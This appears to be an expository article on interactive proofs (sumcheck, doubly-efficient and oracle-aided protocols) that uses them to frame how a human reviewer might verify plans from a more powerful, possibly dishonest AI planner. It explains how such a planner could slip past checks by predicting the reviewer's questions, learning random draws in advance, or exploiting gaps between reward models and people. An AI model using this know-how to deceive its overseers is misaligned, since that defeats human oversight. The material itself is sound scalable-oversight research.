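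Reviewers' questions are surely more predictable than their imaginary coin tosses. Most people start by asking about cost, the deadline and whatever went wrong last time. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, so it should be good at guessing a typical reviewer's next question, and a planner with records of past reviews could guess better. How accurately a given system could predict a given reviewer would have to be measured.

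In the test with the two schedules, suppose the reviewer picks the network in their head, and the planner has a 60% chance of guessing each choice, whatever happened in earlier repetitions. A false claim then survives 10 repetitions with probability 0.6% instead of 0.1%, and the reviewer needs 14 repetitions to bring the probability back below 0.1%. If the planner guesses correctly 90% of the time, the claim survives 10 repetitions with probability 35%, and the reviewer needs 66.

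The shuffling of names matters just as much. If a reviewer flips a fair coin but then swaps only two or three job names by hand, most names stay the same. The planner can then tell which schedule the reviewer started from, even if the two networks are the same apart from their job names, and more repetitions don't help.

Interactive proofs can still work when their randomness is slightly imperfect. Researchers had shown that algorithms which use randomness for speed can work with sources whose bits are biased or related to one another, and Babai and Moran thought it likely that this would extend to interactive proofs. Dodis, Ong and colleagues proved such an extension in *On the (Im)possibility of Cryptography with Imperfect Randomness* (2004). The basic reason is easy to see in a proof with one public random question. Suppose the question consists of 100 coin tosses, and a false claim passes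 for only one in 2^20 of the possible outcomes. If the source is imperfect, but no single outcome has probability above 2^−90, then the false claim passes with probability at most 2^−10. Losing ten bits of unpredictability can therefore raise the error by a factor of up to 2^10.

So a reviewer can compensate for weak randomness by starting with a smaller error, as long as someone can say how weak it is, but nobody can say that for a person who chooses questions by instinct. Dodis and colleagues also proved that several cryptographic tasks, including encryption and zero-knowledge proofs, are impossible if the randomness is even slightly imperfect in this way. Encryption depends on secrecy, as does the test with the hidden coin, so a reviewer with doubtful randomness may be safer with public questions.

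### Dice, and the list they choose from

The reviewer can make the questions unpredictable by choosing them at random. The reviewer numbers the possible questions, waits until the planner has stated its claim, and rolls dice to pick one. This takes almost no effort and removes the reviewer's habits from the choice. The reviewer has to roll the dice or trust whoever does, because if the random numbers came from the planner's own software, the planner could choose its own questions.

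So that a later auditor can trust the questions too, Babai and Moran suggest that everyone could agree on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter. The planner's reply is then worth keeping as a record that later readers can check. This works for a single question and its reply, but not when the reviewer has to toss coins again after the planner has answered. For longer conversations, they mention a committee with at least one trustworthy member. Each member tosses a coin without seeing the others' results, and the committee uses whether the number of heads is odd or even. The outcome is fair as long as one of the coins is fair.

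Random questions have to be drawn from a list, and someone has to write that list. In the theory of interactive proofs this is trivial, because a question is a string of random bits or a number in a known range. Some parts of a plan are also easy to number. A schedule with 40 tasks has 780 pairs of tasks, and the reviewer can pick a pair at random and ask whether the two compete for the same crane. But a random draw will never pick a hazard that neither the planner nor the reviewer has thought of, because it isn't on the list. An experienced reviewer's unprompted question is sometimes valuable for this reason. It makes sense to ask both kinds of question, and to claim a probability of error only for the random ones.

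Even when the reviewer has a complete list of possible questions, choosing among them at random helps only if a false claim would lead to wrong answers on many of them. Suppose a plan has 30 yes-or-no uncertainties, which give about 1.07 billion scenarios, and fails in exactly one. A reviewer who checks 1,000 scenarios at random will find the failure in about one review in a million. The sumcheck protocol avoids this problem by asking about totals over many scenarios, with questions designed so that a planner who gives a false total can escape detection on only a tiny fraction of them.

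## How a series of questions can check every scenario of a plan

In the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised for their 1990 result, the reviewer asks about totals. To have numbers to add up, the reviewer first turns the plan's failure condition into a polynomial, an expression that combines variables by adding, subtracting and multiplying.

### From a failure condition to a polynomial

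Write 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Three rules then translate any logical formula:

- "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "x and y" becomes xy.
- "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. (Without the subtraction, the result would be 2 when both are true.)

Complexity theorists call this translation arithmetization. In the construction job, let x₁ be 1 if supplier A is late, x₂ be 1 if supplier B is late, and x₃ be 1 if the city refuses the permit. "Both suppliers are late" becomes x₁x₂, and adding "or the city refuses the permit" gives

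g = x₁x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃

If both suppliers are late and the city grants the permit, g is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the plan fails. If only supplier A is late, g is 0, and the plan works. Adding up g over all eight scenarios gives 5, the number of failures.

The polynomial g also has a value at inputs such as 10 or 7. "Supplier A is 10 late" means nothing, but g(10, 7, 5) is 70 + 5 − 350 = −275. Arora and Barak remark that being able to use such inputs gives the verifier unexpected power over the prover. They also advise against multiplying out the brackets in long formulas. A failure condition with 200 clauses becomes a product of 200 small factors, and its value at a given point can be found by working out each factor and multiplying the results. Multiplying out the brackets first could produce more terms than a computer can store.

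The protocol does its arithmetic modulo a prime number, here 97, so both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 97. For example, −275 becomes 16, because −275 + 3 × 97 = 16. This keeps the numbers small and gives the reviewer 97 numbers to draw from. The prime has to be larger than the number of scenarios, because modulo 5, for example, a plan that fails in five scenarios would look like one that never fails.

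### An honest planner

The planner claims that the eight values of g add up to 5. The reviewer could check this by adding them, but uses a method that still works when there are too many values to add.

1. The reviewer asks for the total with x₁ left open. The planner adds g over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃, gets 0 + 1 + X + 1, and sends X + 2. The reviewer puts in X = 0 and X = 1, gets 2 and 3, and confirms that they add up to 5. (These are the two failures with supplier A on time and the three with supplier A late.)
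2. The reviewer draws a random number from 0 to 96 and gets 10. Putting it into X + 2 gives 12, so the planner now has to show that g(10, x₂, x₃) adds up to 12 over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃. The reviewer asks for that total with x₂ left open. The planner sends 10Y + 1, and the values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 11, which add up to 12.
3. The reviewer draws 7, which gives 71, and asks for the total with x₃ left open. The planner sends 70 − 69Z. The values at 0 and 1 are 70 and 1, which add up to 71.
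4. The reviewer draws 5, which gives 70 − 345 = −275, or 16. No variables remain, and the planner's claim is now that g(10, 7, 5) = 16. The reviewer works this out from the formula, gets 16, and accepts.

### A planner that claims three failures

Suppose the planner claims that only three scenarios fail. If it sends X + 2, the reviewer will reject at once, because 2 + 3 is 5, not 3. To pass the check, it has to send a false polynomial, such as 3X. The table compares this planner with the honest one, using the same random numbers.

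| Step | Honest planner (claims 5) | Lying planner (claims 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with x₁ open | X + 2 | 3X |
| Reviewer adds the values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Reviewer draws 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Answer with x₂ open | 10Y + 1 | 10Y + 10 |
| Reviewer adds the values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Reviewer draws 7 | 71 | 80 |
| Answer with x₃ open | 70 − 69Z | 70 − 60Z |
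| Reviewer adds the values at 0 and 1 | 70 + 1 = 71 | 70 + 10 = 80 |
| Reviewer draws 5 | 16 | 61 |
| Reviewer computes g(10, 7, 5) | 16, accepts | 16, rejects |

The lying planner passes every check except the last. Its first answer, 3X, equals the true answer, X + 2, only at X = 1. If the reviewer had drawn 1, both would have given 3, and the planner could have told the truth from then on and had its false total accepted. Any of the other 96 numbers leaves the planner with a new false total to defend, in this case 30 instead of 12, and one variable fewer. The true answer would fail the next check, so the planner has to lie again. After the third round, its false claim is about a single value, which the reviewer can compute.

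Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one number in each round can save the planner. Its chance of success is therefore at most 3/97, about 3.1%, whatever it sends. Running the protocol twice reduces the chance to less than 0.1%. This planner did worse than it could have, because 10Y + 10 and 10Y + 1 are parallel, so no draw in the second round could have saved it.

The reviewer can draw the numbers publicly, but must draw each one only after the planner has answered. If the planner knew in advance that the first number would be 10, it could send 93X + 52 as its first answer. Modulo 97, the values at 0 and 1 are 52 and 48, which add up to 3 as required, and the value at 10 is 12, which is correct. The planner could then answer the remaining questions honestly and pass.

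A planner with a true claim must also answer every question correctly. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give an example in which the prover starts with the correct total and answers the first question correctly. The prover then gives a false second answer that is consistent with the first. Every check passes except the last, so the verifier rejects the true claim.

### Why the last check uses an impossible scenario

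Suppose the reviewer drew only 0s and 1s, so that every question was about scenarios that could happen. A planner who wanted to hide one failing scenario could give true numbers for every branch that doesn't contain it. Each draw would then have an even chance of sending the reviewer into a branch where all the numbers are true. The reviewer would catch the lie only by reaching the hidden scenario, which has a chance of 1 in 8 with three uncertainties and about 1 in a trillion with 40.

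An error in a single scenario is easier to find when the reviewer can also use numbers other than 0 and 1. Suppose somebody forgot about the suppliers and wrote the failure condition as x₃ alone. This formula is wrong in only one of the eight scenarios, the one where both suppliers are late and the city grants the permit. At (10, 7, 5) it gives 5, while g gives 16. The two polynomials differ wherever the first two numbers are both nonzero and the third is not 1. That is about 97% of all points, so checking one random point will almost always reveal the mistake.

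The last check is the only step that uses any information about the plan. Until then, the reviewer only compares the planner's answers with one another. So the reviewer needs a formula that they can evaluate at (10, 7, 5). A supplier's records can show whether supplier A was late, but not what happens when it is "10 late". This is why *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) looks for new protocols for tasks that depend on human judgment or a database.

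### Forty uncertainties

A plan with 40 yes-or-no uncertainties has about 1.1 trillion scenarios, and the protocol takes 40 rounds. A convenient prime is 2^61 − 1, which has 19 digits. If all the planner's answers are straight lines, as above, the protocol accepts a false total with probability at most about 40/2^61, or one in 58 quadrillion. Claiming that the plan never fails means claiming that the total is 0. If exactly one scenario fails, the true total is 1, and the same bound applies to the false claim of 0.

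The reviewer receives 80 numbers, two for each line. A brute-force planner has to evaluate g about 2.2 trillion times, which takes 37 minutes at a billion evaluations a second.

When each uncertainty appears only once in the failure condition, the planner needs only straight lines. This case is very easy, however, because the average of g over all scenarios is its value with every variable set to 1/2. In the construction job, g(1/2, 1/2, 1/2) = 1/4 + 1/2 − 1/8 = 5/8, so five of the eight scenarios fail. A reviewer who can evaluate a polynomial of this kind can therefore count the failures in one step, without a planner.

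The planner's help matters when an uncertainty appears in several places. Suppose a different plan fails if suppliers A and B are both late, or if supplier A is late and the crane is unavailable. If x₃ now stands for the crane being unavailable, the rules give x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₁²x₂x₃. Setting every variable to 1/2 gives 7/16, which would mean 3.5 failing scenarios out of eight, but the true number is 3. Replacing x₁², which causes the error, with x₁ would fix it, but in a long formula this means multiplying out the brackets.

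The sumcheck protocol handles such formulas without multiplying them out. If an uncertainty appears 20 times in the formula, the planner's answer for it is a curve of degree at most 20, which takes 21 numbers to describe. Two different curves of this kind can agree at up to 20 points, so up to 20 of the numbers the reviewer might pick in that round would let a false answer pass. In general, with n uncertainties, degree at most d in each and a prime p, the chance that a false total survives is at most nd/p. With 40 uncertainties that each appear 20 times, the reviewer receives 840 numbers, and that chance is still below one in a quadrillion.

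### Plans that have to respond to events

Some claims involve replies. "Whatever the weather, the manager can book a crew that keeps the job on schedule" combines a "for every" with a "there is". Let y be 1 if it rains and z be 1 if the manager books the indoor crew, and suppose the job stays on schedule when the crew matches the weather. As a polynomial, this is f = yz + (1 − y)(1 − z). (Both cases can't be true at once, so a plain sum is enough for the "or".)

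"There is a z" means that f is 1 for z = 0 or for z = 1, so the "or" rule gives (1 − y) + y − (1 − y)y = 1 − y + y². "For every y" means that this expression must be 1 at both y = 0 and y = 1, so we multiply the two values. Both are 1, so the product is 1 and the claim is true.

The y² is a sign of trouble. Each "there is" and each "for every" multiplies two polynomials and can double the degree, so 40 of them in a row could lead to a degree of 2^40. The planner's answers would then have over a trillion coefficients. Shamir's proof that IP equals PSPACE needed a way to keep the degree low. Arora and Barak give two ways, one that adds extra variables to the formula and another that uses the fact that 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The original claim depends only on the values at 0 and 1, so the planner can replace y² by y, which turns 1 − y + y² into 1. The reviewer checks the replacement in an extra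 round:

1. For "every y", the planner sends the reduced polynomial, which is the constant 1. The reviewer confirms that 1 × 1 = 1 and draws 10. The value there is 1.
2. The reviewer asks for the polynomial before the replacement. The planner sends 1 − Y + Y². Its values at 0 and 1 are both 1, and the straight line through them has the value 1 at 10, as it should. The reviewer draws 6, which gives 31.
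3. The reviewer asks for f with y = 6 and z left open. The planner sends 11Z − 5. The values at 0 and 1 are −5 and 6, and the "or" rule gives −5 + 6 + 30 = 31, as it should. The reviewer draws 4, which gives 39.
4. The reviewer computes f(6, 4) = 24 + (−5)(−3) = 39 and accepts.

With 40 alternating moves, the extra rounds bring the total to between 800 and 900, but almost every answer has at most three coefficients. Any claim in PSPACE can be translated into a formula of this kind, so the result covers the whole class. This includes plans against an opponent, where the opponent's moves take the place of the weather.

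### A proposal to certify game plans

In *Arithmetic Reinforcement Learning and Certifiable Game Plans*, Wäldchen proposes to use this protocol to let a human auditor check the plan of a more powerful AI system that may be hostile. The proposal contrasts such plans with mathematical proofs, where a list of small steps back to the axioms is enough. It lists four complications for plans in the real world:

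- The same action can lead to different outcomes.
- The world contains other intelligent agents, including the AI system itself.
- The AI system may know the rules of the world better than the auditor does.
- It is unclear how far into the future the model should reach.

Wäldchen sees a way to handle chance and other agents, because deciding who wins a game of limited length is in PSPACE. The proposal still assumes that everybody knows exactly how the environment works and that only the result up to some fixed time matters. These assumptions leave out much of what makes real plans hard to review. If the planner's model of the world is better than the auditor's, a correct proof about the auditor's model may still mislead.

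The formula in such a proof describes the starting position, the permitted moves and the winning condition. Wäldchen points out that the protocol's checks closely resemble the Bellman equation, a basic equation of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards). If the only reward comes at the end, this equation sets the value of a position to the best value that the next move can reach. Arithmetic modulo a prime has no largest number (modulo 97, for example, 96 + 1 is 0), so the proposal replaces "best" with the "or" rule, x + y − xy, which gives the same result when every value is 0 or 1. Games with rewards along the way also fit if winning means reaching a certain total.

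Wäldchen proposes training a neural network on a small game such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four or Hex until it can predict whether a player can still win. The network would then be trained to give the polynomials that the protocol requires, and Wäldchen would measure how often its answers pass the checks. The proposal reports no results, and Wäldchen calls none of its three ideas for the network's design fully satisfactory. One open question is whether the method would still work if the network sometimes made mistakes. This matters because a network can predict the winner correctly without being able to compute the value of a polynomial at (10, 7, 5).

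The AI system may not need to learn this itself, since it could pass the work to a conventional program. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that counts the solutions of formulas with "for every" and "there is" and proves each count with a protocol related to sumcheck. The program uses binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that merge identical cases and so can avoid listing every scenario. Its intermediate results already contain the polynomials that the protocol needs, so the proof adds only modest work.

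In the paper's experiments, the program was competitive with leading solvers on standard benchmarks, the verifier's running time was negligible, and the chance of error was at most 10^−10. For comparison, the paper notes that written proofs for hard logical formulas can run to petabytes. But in the worst case, the diagrams grow exponentially.

### Proofs that the planner can afford

In the classical protocols for IP = PSPACE, the prover's time grows at least like 2^(S log S) for a computation that uses S bits of memory (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*). A computation with 40 bits of memory either stops within about a trillion steps or runs forever, but proving its result would take about 10^64 steps if the formula is taken at face value.

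Earlier interactive proofs allowed the prover unlimited computing power. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum asked for proofs that an ordinary computer could produce, in a paper called "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. In these proofs, now called doubly-efficient, the honest prover's time is polynomial in the time the computation itself takes, and the verifier needs far less time than the computation. According to MIT's notes, the prover's time should in practice be proportional to the computation's. A false claim still has almost no chance of passing, even if a dishonest prover has unlimited computing power.

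*Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) uses the example of a smartwatch that sends a calculation to a server and needs to check the result. The calculation consists of simple steps, called gates, arranged in layers. The bottom layer holds the input, each gate combines two values from the layer below it, and the top layer holds the result.

A watch that checks one random path from the result down to the input could easily miss a single false value. At each step, it would get the two values behind the current one and pick one at random to check next. Jin shows that if the server gives a false value for a single gate near the bottom of a calculation with d layers, this path reaches that gate with probability of about 1/2^d. The protocol therefore turns the values in each layer into a polynomial, so that one false gate changes the values at almost every point, as with the forgotten suppliers.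 Each value in a layer is then a sum over gates in the layer below, and the sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about one layer to claims about two points in the next.

If each claim led to two in the next layer, there would soon be millions, so the server sends the values along the line through the two points. The watch checks the values at the two ends and picks a random spot on the line, which leaves a single claim. At the bottom, the watch has a claim about the input, which it can check because it has the input. According to Jin, this last check is the heaviest work the watch does.

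In a simple version of the protocol, a calculation with a billion gates in 100 layers takes about 60 rounds per layer, or about 6,000 in total, with a few numbers in each round. A laptop could easily check this proof, provided that the calculation's wiring is regular enough for the laptop to evaluate without looking at every gate.

### A reviewer with an hour

Doubly-efficient proofs are more relevant than IP = PSPACE to a reviewer who has an hour. A real planner has done a large but finite computation, and the reviewer wants to decide whether to believe the result without repeating the computation.

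Suppose a plan for a large site lists 1,000 possible hazards and includes a table showing which pairs can occur at the same time. The plan works if no more than four hazards occur at once. The planner claims that no five can occur together, assuming that five hazards can occur together if every pair of them can. There are about 8.25 trillion groups of five.

*On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2018) gives a protocol for this kind of claim. Numbering 1,000 hazards takes ten binary digits, so a group of five hazards takes 50. The planner has to show that a polynomial in these 50 variables adds up to 0, which takes 50 rounds of sumcheck with five numbers in each answer. A single bad group would make the true total 120, because the sum counts the same five hazards in every order.

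The planner's work takes roughly 1,000^5, or 10^15, steps. At a billion steps a second, the reviewer's laptop would need over 11 days to repeat it, while a thousand processors at that speed would need about 17 minutes. To check the proof, the laptop goes through 50 easy rounds and makes a few passes through a table of 499,500 pairs, which should take a few seconds.

Goldreich points out that doubly-efficient proofs exist only for claims that a computer could settle by itself in polynomial time, because it could run both the prover and the verifier. A planner can use one to prove a result that it actually worked out, but generally not to prove that a plan works in all 2^300 scenarios, unless the plan's structure made that feasible to work out.

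Some computations also need many layers. A simulation that goes through a project day by day, for example, has at least one layer per day. The planner can report the state of the simulation at intermediate times, which splits one long claim into, say, 1,000 short ones. If only one of these is false, checking a random claim would catch it once in 1,000 tries on average. The known protocols therefore use further questions to turn one false claim into many, so that a small random sample is enough. Chen and colleagues use this approach for every computation with polynomial memory and up to about n^(log n) steps for an input of length n, which is the widest range so far. Nobody has yet done the same for all of PSPACE, the problems that can be solved with polynomial memory.

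Costs and durations are also hard to check, because the usual protocols need exact arithmetic and planning software mostly uses rounded decimals. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) present what they believe are the first doubly-efficient proofs in which both sides round their numbers. The reviewer sets a tolerance, and the protocol rejects with high probability any claimed result that differs from the exact one by more than this. It always accepts an honest planner's result that falls within a second, smaller tolerance. Results between the two tolerances may be accepted or rejected.

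Rounding could let a dishonest planner hide a false answer. With decimals, a false answer can be very close to the true one at the random point, whereas modulo a prime the two are either equal or different. The planner could therefore shrink its error in every round until the reviewer mistakes it for rounding. Das and his co-authors prevent this by setting the reviewer's thresholds in reverse order, starting from the last check, so that a large error at the start is still visible at the end. This takes extra digits of precision, and the number required in their analysis grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

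### What the reviewer can leave to software

A person can work through the construction example by hand in a few minutes. With 40 uncertainties, they would have to multiply 19-digit numbers and evaluate a long formula without a mistake, so a program has to do it. The program draws a random number after each answer, checks that the planner's numbers add up and evaluates the formula at the end. It can be short enough for a second programmer to read in full. Like the dice, it has to come from the reviewer or somebody they trust.

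Software also has to turn the plan into a formula or a circuit, which is harder to get right. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011), which describes an early implementation, calls the need for a circuit the main obstacle to more general systems. It also found that the verifier saves little time on computations that are nearly as quick to do as to read, so a reviewer should redo those. As with written certificates, a mistake in the translation can make the result wrong, and none of the 50 or 6,000 rounds would reveal it.

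The reviewer's hour is better used to check the claim and the facts behind it. In the hazard example, the reviewer can ask whether four simultaneous hazards is really the limit, whether the list leaves out a hazard, and whether five hazards that are compatible in pairs can all happen at once. The reviewer can also compare part of the table with what they know about the site. At one pair a second, reading the whole table would take 139 hours, so even here the reviewer has to sample the entries or trust whoever wrote them.

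## Plans whose outcome depends on human judgment or facts about the world

The construction job came with a formula that gave exactly the scenarios in which the plan fails. Suppose the plan also needs approval from a safety officer, who looks at how the crew intends to work and says yes or no. Nobody has a formula for the officer's decisions. Reviewers, like everyone else, can only find out whether the officer would approve a way of working by describing it and asking.

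Complexity theorists call a source an oracle if it answers questions but nobody can write down how it works. Chen and colleagues treat human judgment as an oracle, along with outside databases such as the web.

### Why the polynomial method fails

Suppose a way of working has 20 yes-or-no features, such as night work or scaffolding on the street side, and the planner claims that the officer would approve all 1,048,576 combinations. The last check in the sumcheck protocol would need the value at a random point such as (10, 7, ...), but the officer can't judge a job with "10 night work".

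Mathematically, such a value exists. With only two features, write O(0,0), O(0,1), O(1,0) and O(1,1) for the officer's four answers. The simplest polynomial that agrees with them has the value 54·O(0,0) − 63·O(0,1) − 60·O(1,0) + 70·O(1,1) at the point (10, 7). Every answer affects the result, so the reviewer needs all four. With 20 features, the reviewer needs all 1,048,576, which is the work the protocol was supposed to save. The planner could supply the value, but the reviewer couldn't check it.

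So sumcheck fails here, and a short argument rules out every other protocol too. Suppose the reviewer may question the planner at any length but can ask the officer only 1,000 questions. If the officer would approve every combination, the reviewer accepts an honest planner's claim. With over a million combinations, there is at least one that the reviewer has less than a 0.1% chance of asking the officer about. Now suppose the officer would reject only that combination. The planner can still answer as it would if the officer approved everything. Unless the reviewer asks the officer about that combination, the two interviews are identical, so the reviewer accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one.

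With a written formula, the planner can't hide a bad scenario like this, because changing one scenario changes the polynomial at nearly every point.

In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some coNP claims have no interactive proof. Until the announcement of December 1989, this looked like evidence that coNP claims had no interactive proofs at all. A result relativizes if it remains true when the prover and verifier both have access to any oracle, and IP = PSPACE does not relativize. In 1994 Richard Chang and six co-authors showed that it fails even for an oracle that gives random answers. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the PCP theorem, which lets a verifier check a suitably encoded written proof by reading three random bits of it, also does not relativize.

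Cryptography doesn't solve the general case. Alessandro Chiesa and Siqi Liu proved in 2020 that several kinds of proof are impossible for computations that query an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that no short argument can verify computations with a random oracle in general, even if the verifier may ask questions and the prover has limited computing power. They note that short written arguments do exist for some other oracles, so the answer depends on how much structure the oracle has. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), a planner also can't in general prove a claim about a random oracle while keeping its evidence hidden.

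### Does every useful result have to relativize?

Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute as claiming that an interactive-proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because human reviewers, like the safety officer, are oracles.

The rule that a result must relativize to apply to human judges is only a rule of thumb, partly because "non-relativizing result" has no exact definition in this context. Proofs that don't relativize often use stronger methods, so finding a way to use one with human judges would be good news. The rule also covers only reviews that rest on a person's judgment, and a program that checks a formal statement can use other techniques. A result that relativizes may still not apply, because an oracle that both sides can consult models what people can judge but leaves out the limits of what the AI system can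 judge.

People's answers have regularities that a planner could exploit or respect. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors note that developers already build reward models, which are neural networks trained on a limited number of examples to imitate human ratings. A neural network is an enormous formula, so the polynomial method could in principle verify claims about its ratings. But such a proof would cover only the network's ratings, and a planner that searches for plans the network rates highly may find the ones on which the network and the officer disagree.

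### Plans that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility results by restricting the claim. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose a planner recommends site B for a warehouse. The recommendation rests on 10,000 yes-or-no judgments by specialists, which an agreed rule combines, and it would survive 500 wrong answers (ε = 5%). If all 10,000 questions are known in advance, the protocol goes like this:

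1. The planner works out all the questions and answers and claims that they lead to site B.
2. The planner and the reviewer's software run an interactive proof of proximity on this list. The software doesn't read the list. The proof only guarantees that the software will probably reject if more than 5% of the list would have to change before it led to site B. At the end, the software names a few entries that it needs to see.
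3. The planner sends those questions and answers. The software checks that they fit the proof, and the reviewer puts each question to a real specialist and compares the answers.
4. The planner proves, with a doubly-efficient proof, that these are the questions the plan calls for and not easier ones.

Suppose the specialists' true answers don't lead to site B. Because the result is robust, no list that differs from the true one in at most 5% of its entries leads there either. The true list would therefore almost certainly fail step 2. The planner can pass only by sending false entries. Step 3 catches false answers, and step 4 catches false questions.

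### Checksums for questions that depend on earlier answers

Real questions often depend on earlier answers. For example, a specialist who finds that the soil is poor will ask different questions about the foundations. In step 4, the planner would then have to prove that the later questions follow from the earlier answers, which came from the oracle. Another proof of proximity can check this, but it only shows that some list close to the true earlier answers leads to these questions. Many lists are close, so a dishonest planner could use a different one in each proof.

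Chen and colleagues therefore make the planner send a checksum of each stage's list at the start. Suppose the true answers at some stage are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the planner could change one of them without being caught. Changing the second gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, and changing the fifth gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Both lists add up to 4, but if each answer is multiplied by its position before adding, the totals are 10 and 13. Once the planner has sent 4 and 10, only one list that differs from the true answers in at most one place matches both totals.

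The planner may still have lied in that one place, but it now has to tell the same lie in every proof, and a robust result can tolerate that lie. For yes-or-no answers, the checksum needs two numbers for each error it covers, so 500 possible errors need 1,000 numbers.

A version that relies on cryptography is simpler. The planner sends a short fingerprint that fixes the whole list, proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to site B, and then reveals 2/ε entries that the reviewer picks at random. With ε = 5% that is 40 entries, and a list with more than 500 wrong answers goes undetected at most 13% of the time. Repeating the check lowers that chance. The guarantee holds only against a planner that can't break the cryptography.

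Chen and colleagues report these resource requirements, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Here *n* is the length of the input, ℓ the number of questions the plan calls for, *D* the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation, and *d* the number of stages. The two versions without cryptography accept a false claim with probability at most 1/2^σ.

| Setting | Holds against | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
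|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known in advance | Any planner | σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | σ/ε | *D* |
| Robust, questions in *d* stages | Any planner | σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | σ*d*/ε | *dD* |
| Robust, with cryptography | Planners that can't break it | 1/ε + *n* | 1/ε | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Planners that can't break it | *n* | 1 | Few |

In the first two rows, a more robust plan needs fewer human judgments, but the software has to read more. With 10,000 questions, εℓ is 500 if the plan tolerates 5% wrong answers and 100 if it tolerates 1%.

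Asking at random, after the planner has fixed its answers, is necessary even for robust plans. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) considers written proofs that anyone can check by a fixed procedure, with only a short string of shared random bits. No such proof works unless the checker puts a number of questions to the oracle proportional to the number in the plan, however long the proof is. Before it picks its claim, a dishonest planner has everything that determines which answers the checker will look up. (*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also deals with robust computations, with a reviewer who can take the planner back to an earlier point in the conversation.)

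### How many answers to check

If the result changes only when at least 5% of the answers are wrong, a reviewer who checks 59 random answers has about a 95% chance of finding a wrong one when the result has changed, because 0.95^59 is 0.0485. The number of checks is the same whether the plan calls for 10,000 judgments or 10 million. If one wrong answer among 10,000 is enough to ruin the plan, the reviewer needs 9,500 checks for the same chance.

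| Wrong answers needed to change the result, out of 10,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14 |
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | about 300 |
| 10 | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

At ten minutes per judgment, 59 checks take about ten hours and 9,500 take about 1,580 hours.

This assumes an honest planner knows exactly what the specialists would say. If it predicts them correctly 98% of the time, 59 checks will turn up at least one mistake about 70% of the time, so a reviewer who rejects after any mistake will usually reject a true claim. Allowing a few mistakes solves this if the result can tolerate a high enough error rate compared with the honest planner's. Suppose the result still holds when 10% of the answers are wrong, and the reviewer accepts if at most 5 of 100 random checks fail. An honest planner with 2% wrong answers passes about 98% of the time, and a planner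 with more than 10% wrong answers passes less than 6% of the time.

A reviewer can also choose where to sample. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it. If the planner says that two thirds of the papers do and the claim is false, the planner must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as supportive. That is at least a quarter of the papers it lists as supportive, so checking 11 of those at random gives a 95% chance of finding a misreported one. If the planner says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper is enough to make the claim false, and the reviewer has to check 48 of the 50 for the same chance.

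### Databases that can answer impossible questions

The last row of the costs table doesn't need a robust plan. Some oracles can answer the sumcheck protocol's impossible questions, because their answers come from a polynomial of low degree. Suppose a plan looks up 10,000 entries in a register of suppliers. The planner fixes one polynomial that passes through all the lookups and another that passes through all the answers. The reviewer picks a random point, gets the value of both polynomials there, and checks them against the register with one question. If one of the 10,000 answers is false, the polynomials disagree with the register at nearly every point.

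Any database can be turned into a polynomial like this. The value at one point depends on every entry, as with the officer's four answers, but a computer can add up a million entries in well under a second. The reviewer needs someone they trust to hold the whole register and compute the sum. That seems feasible for a land registry or a parts catalogue, but much harder for the web, whose contents change constantly. For a person's judgment, someone would first have to ask the person every possible question. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, and they leave that broader class as an open problem.

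### Which plans are robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that changes when a few of them answer differently doesn't mean much. They also suggest making plans robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Li and colleagues say that one should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments at each step but fails if one of them is wrong.

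Such suspicion doesn't remove single points of failure, though. In the construction job, either supplier can replace the other, but a refused permit stops the plan even if every other answer was right. A legal contract has the same problem if every passage must be correct. Chen and colleagues use contracts as an example of something too long for people to check. They take the example from Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, who mention multimillion-dollar losses from misplaced commas.

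Asking several people the same question guards against their occasional mistakes, but it helps less against a dishonest planner. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong, so the planner puts each question to 11 people and takes the majority answer. A dishonest planner can reverse one majority by misreporting only six of the 11,000 answers, and a reviewer would need about 4,300 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding one of those six. The reviewer would do better to ask all 1,000 questions again, once each. Redundancy saves checks only if the plan's final result is itself decided by something like a vote, with a wide margin.

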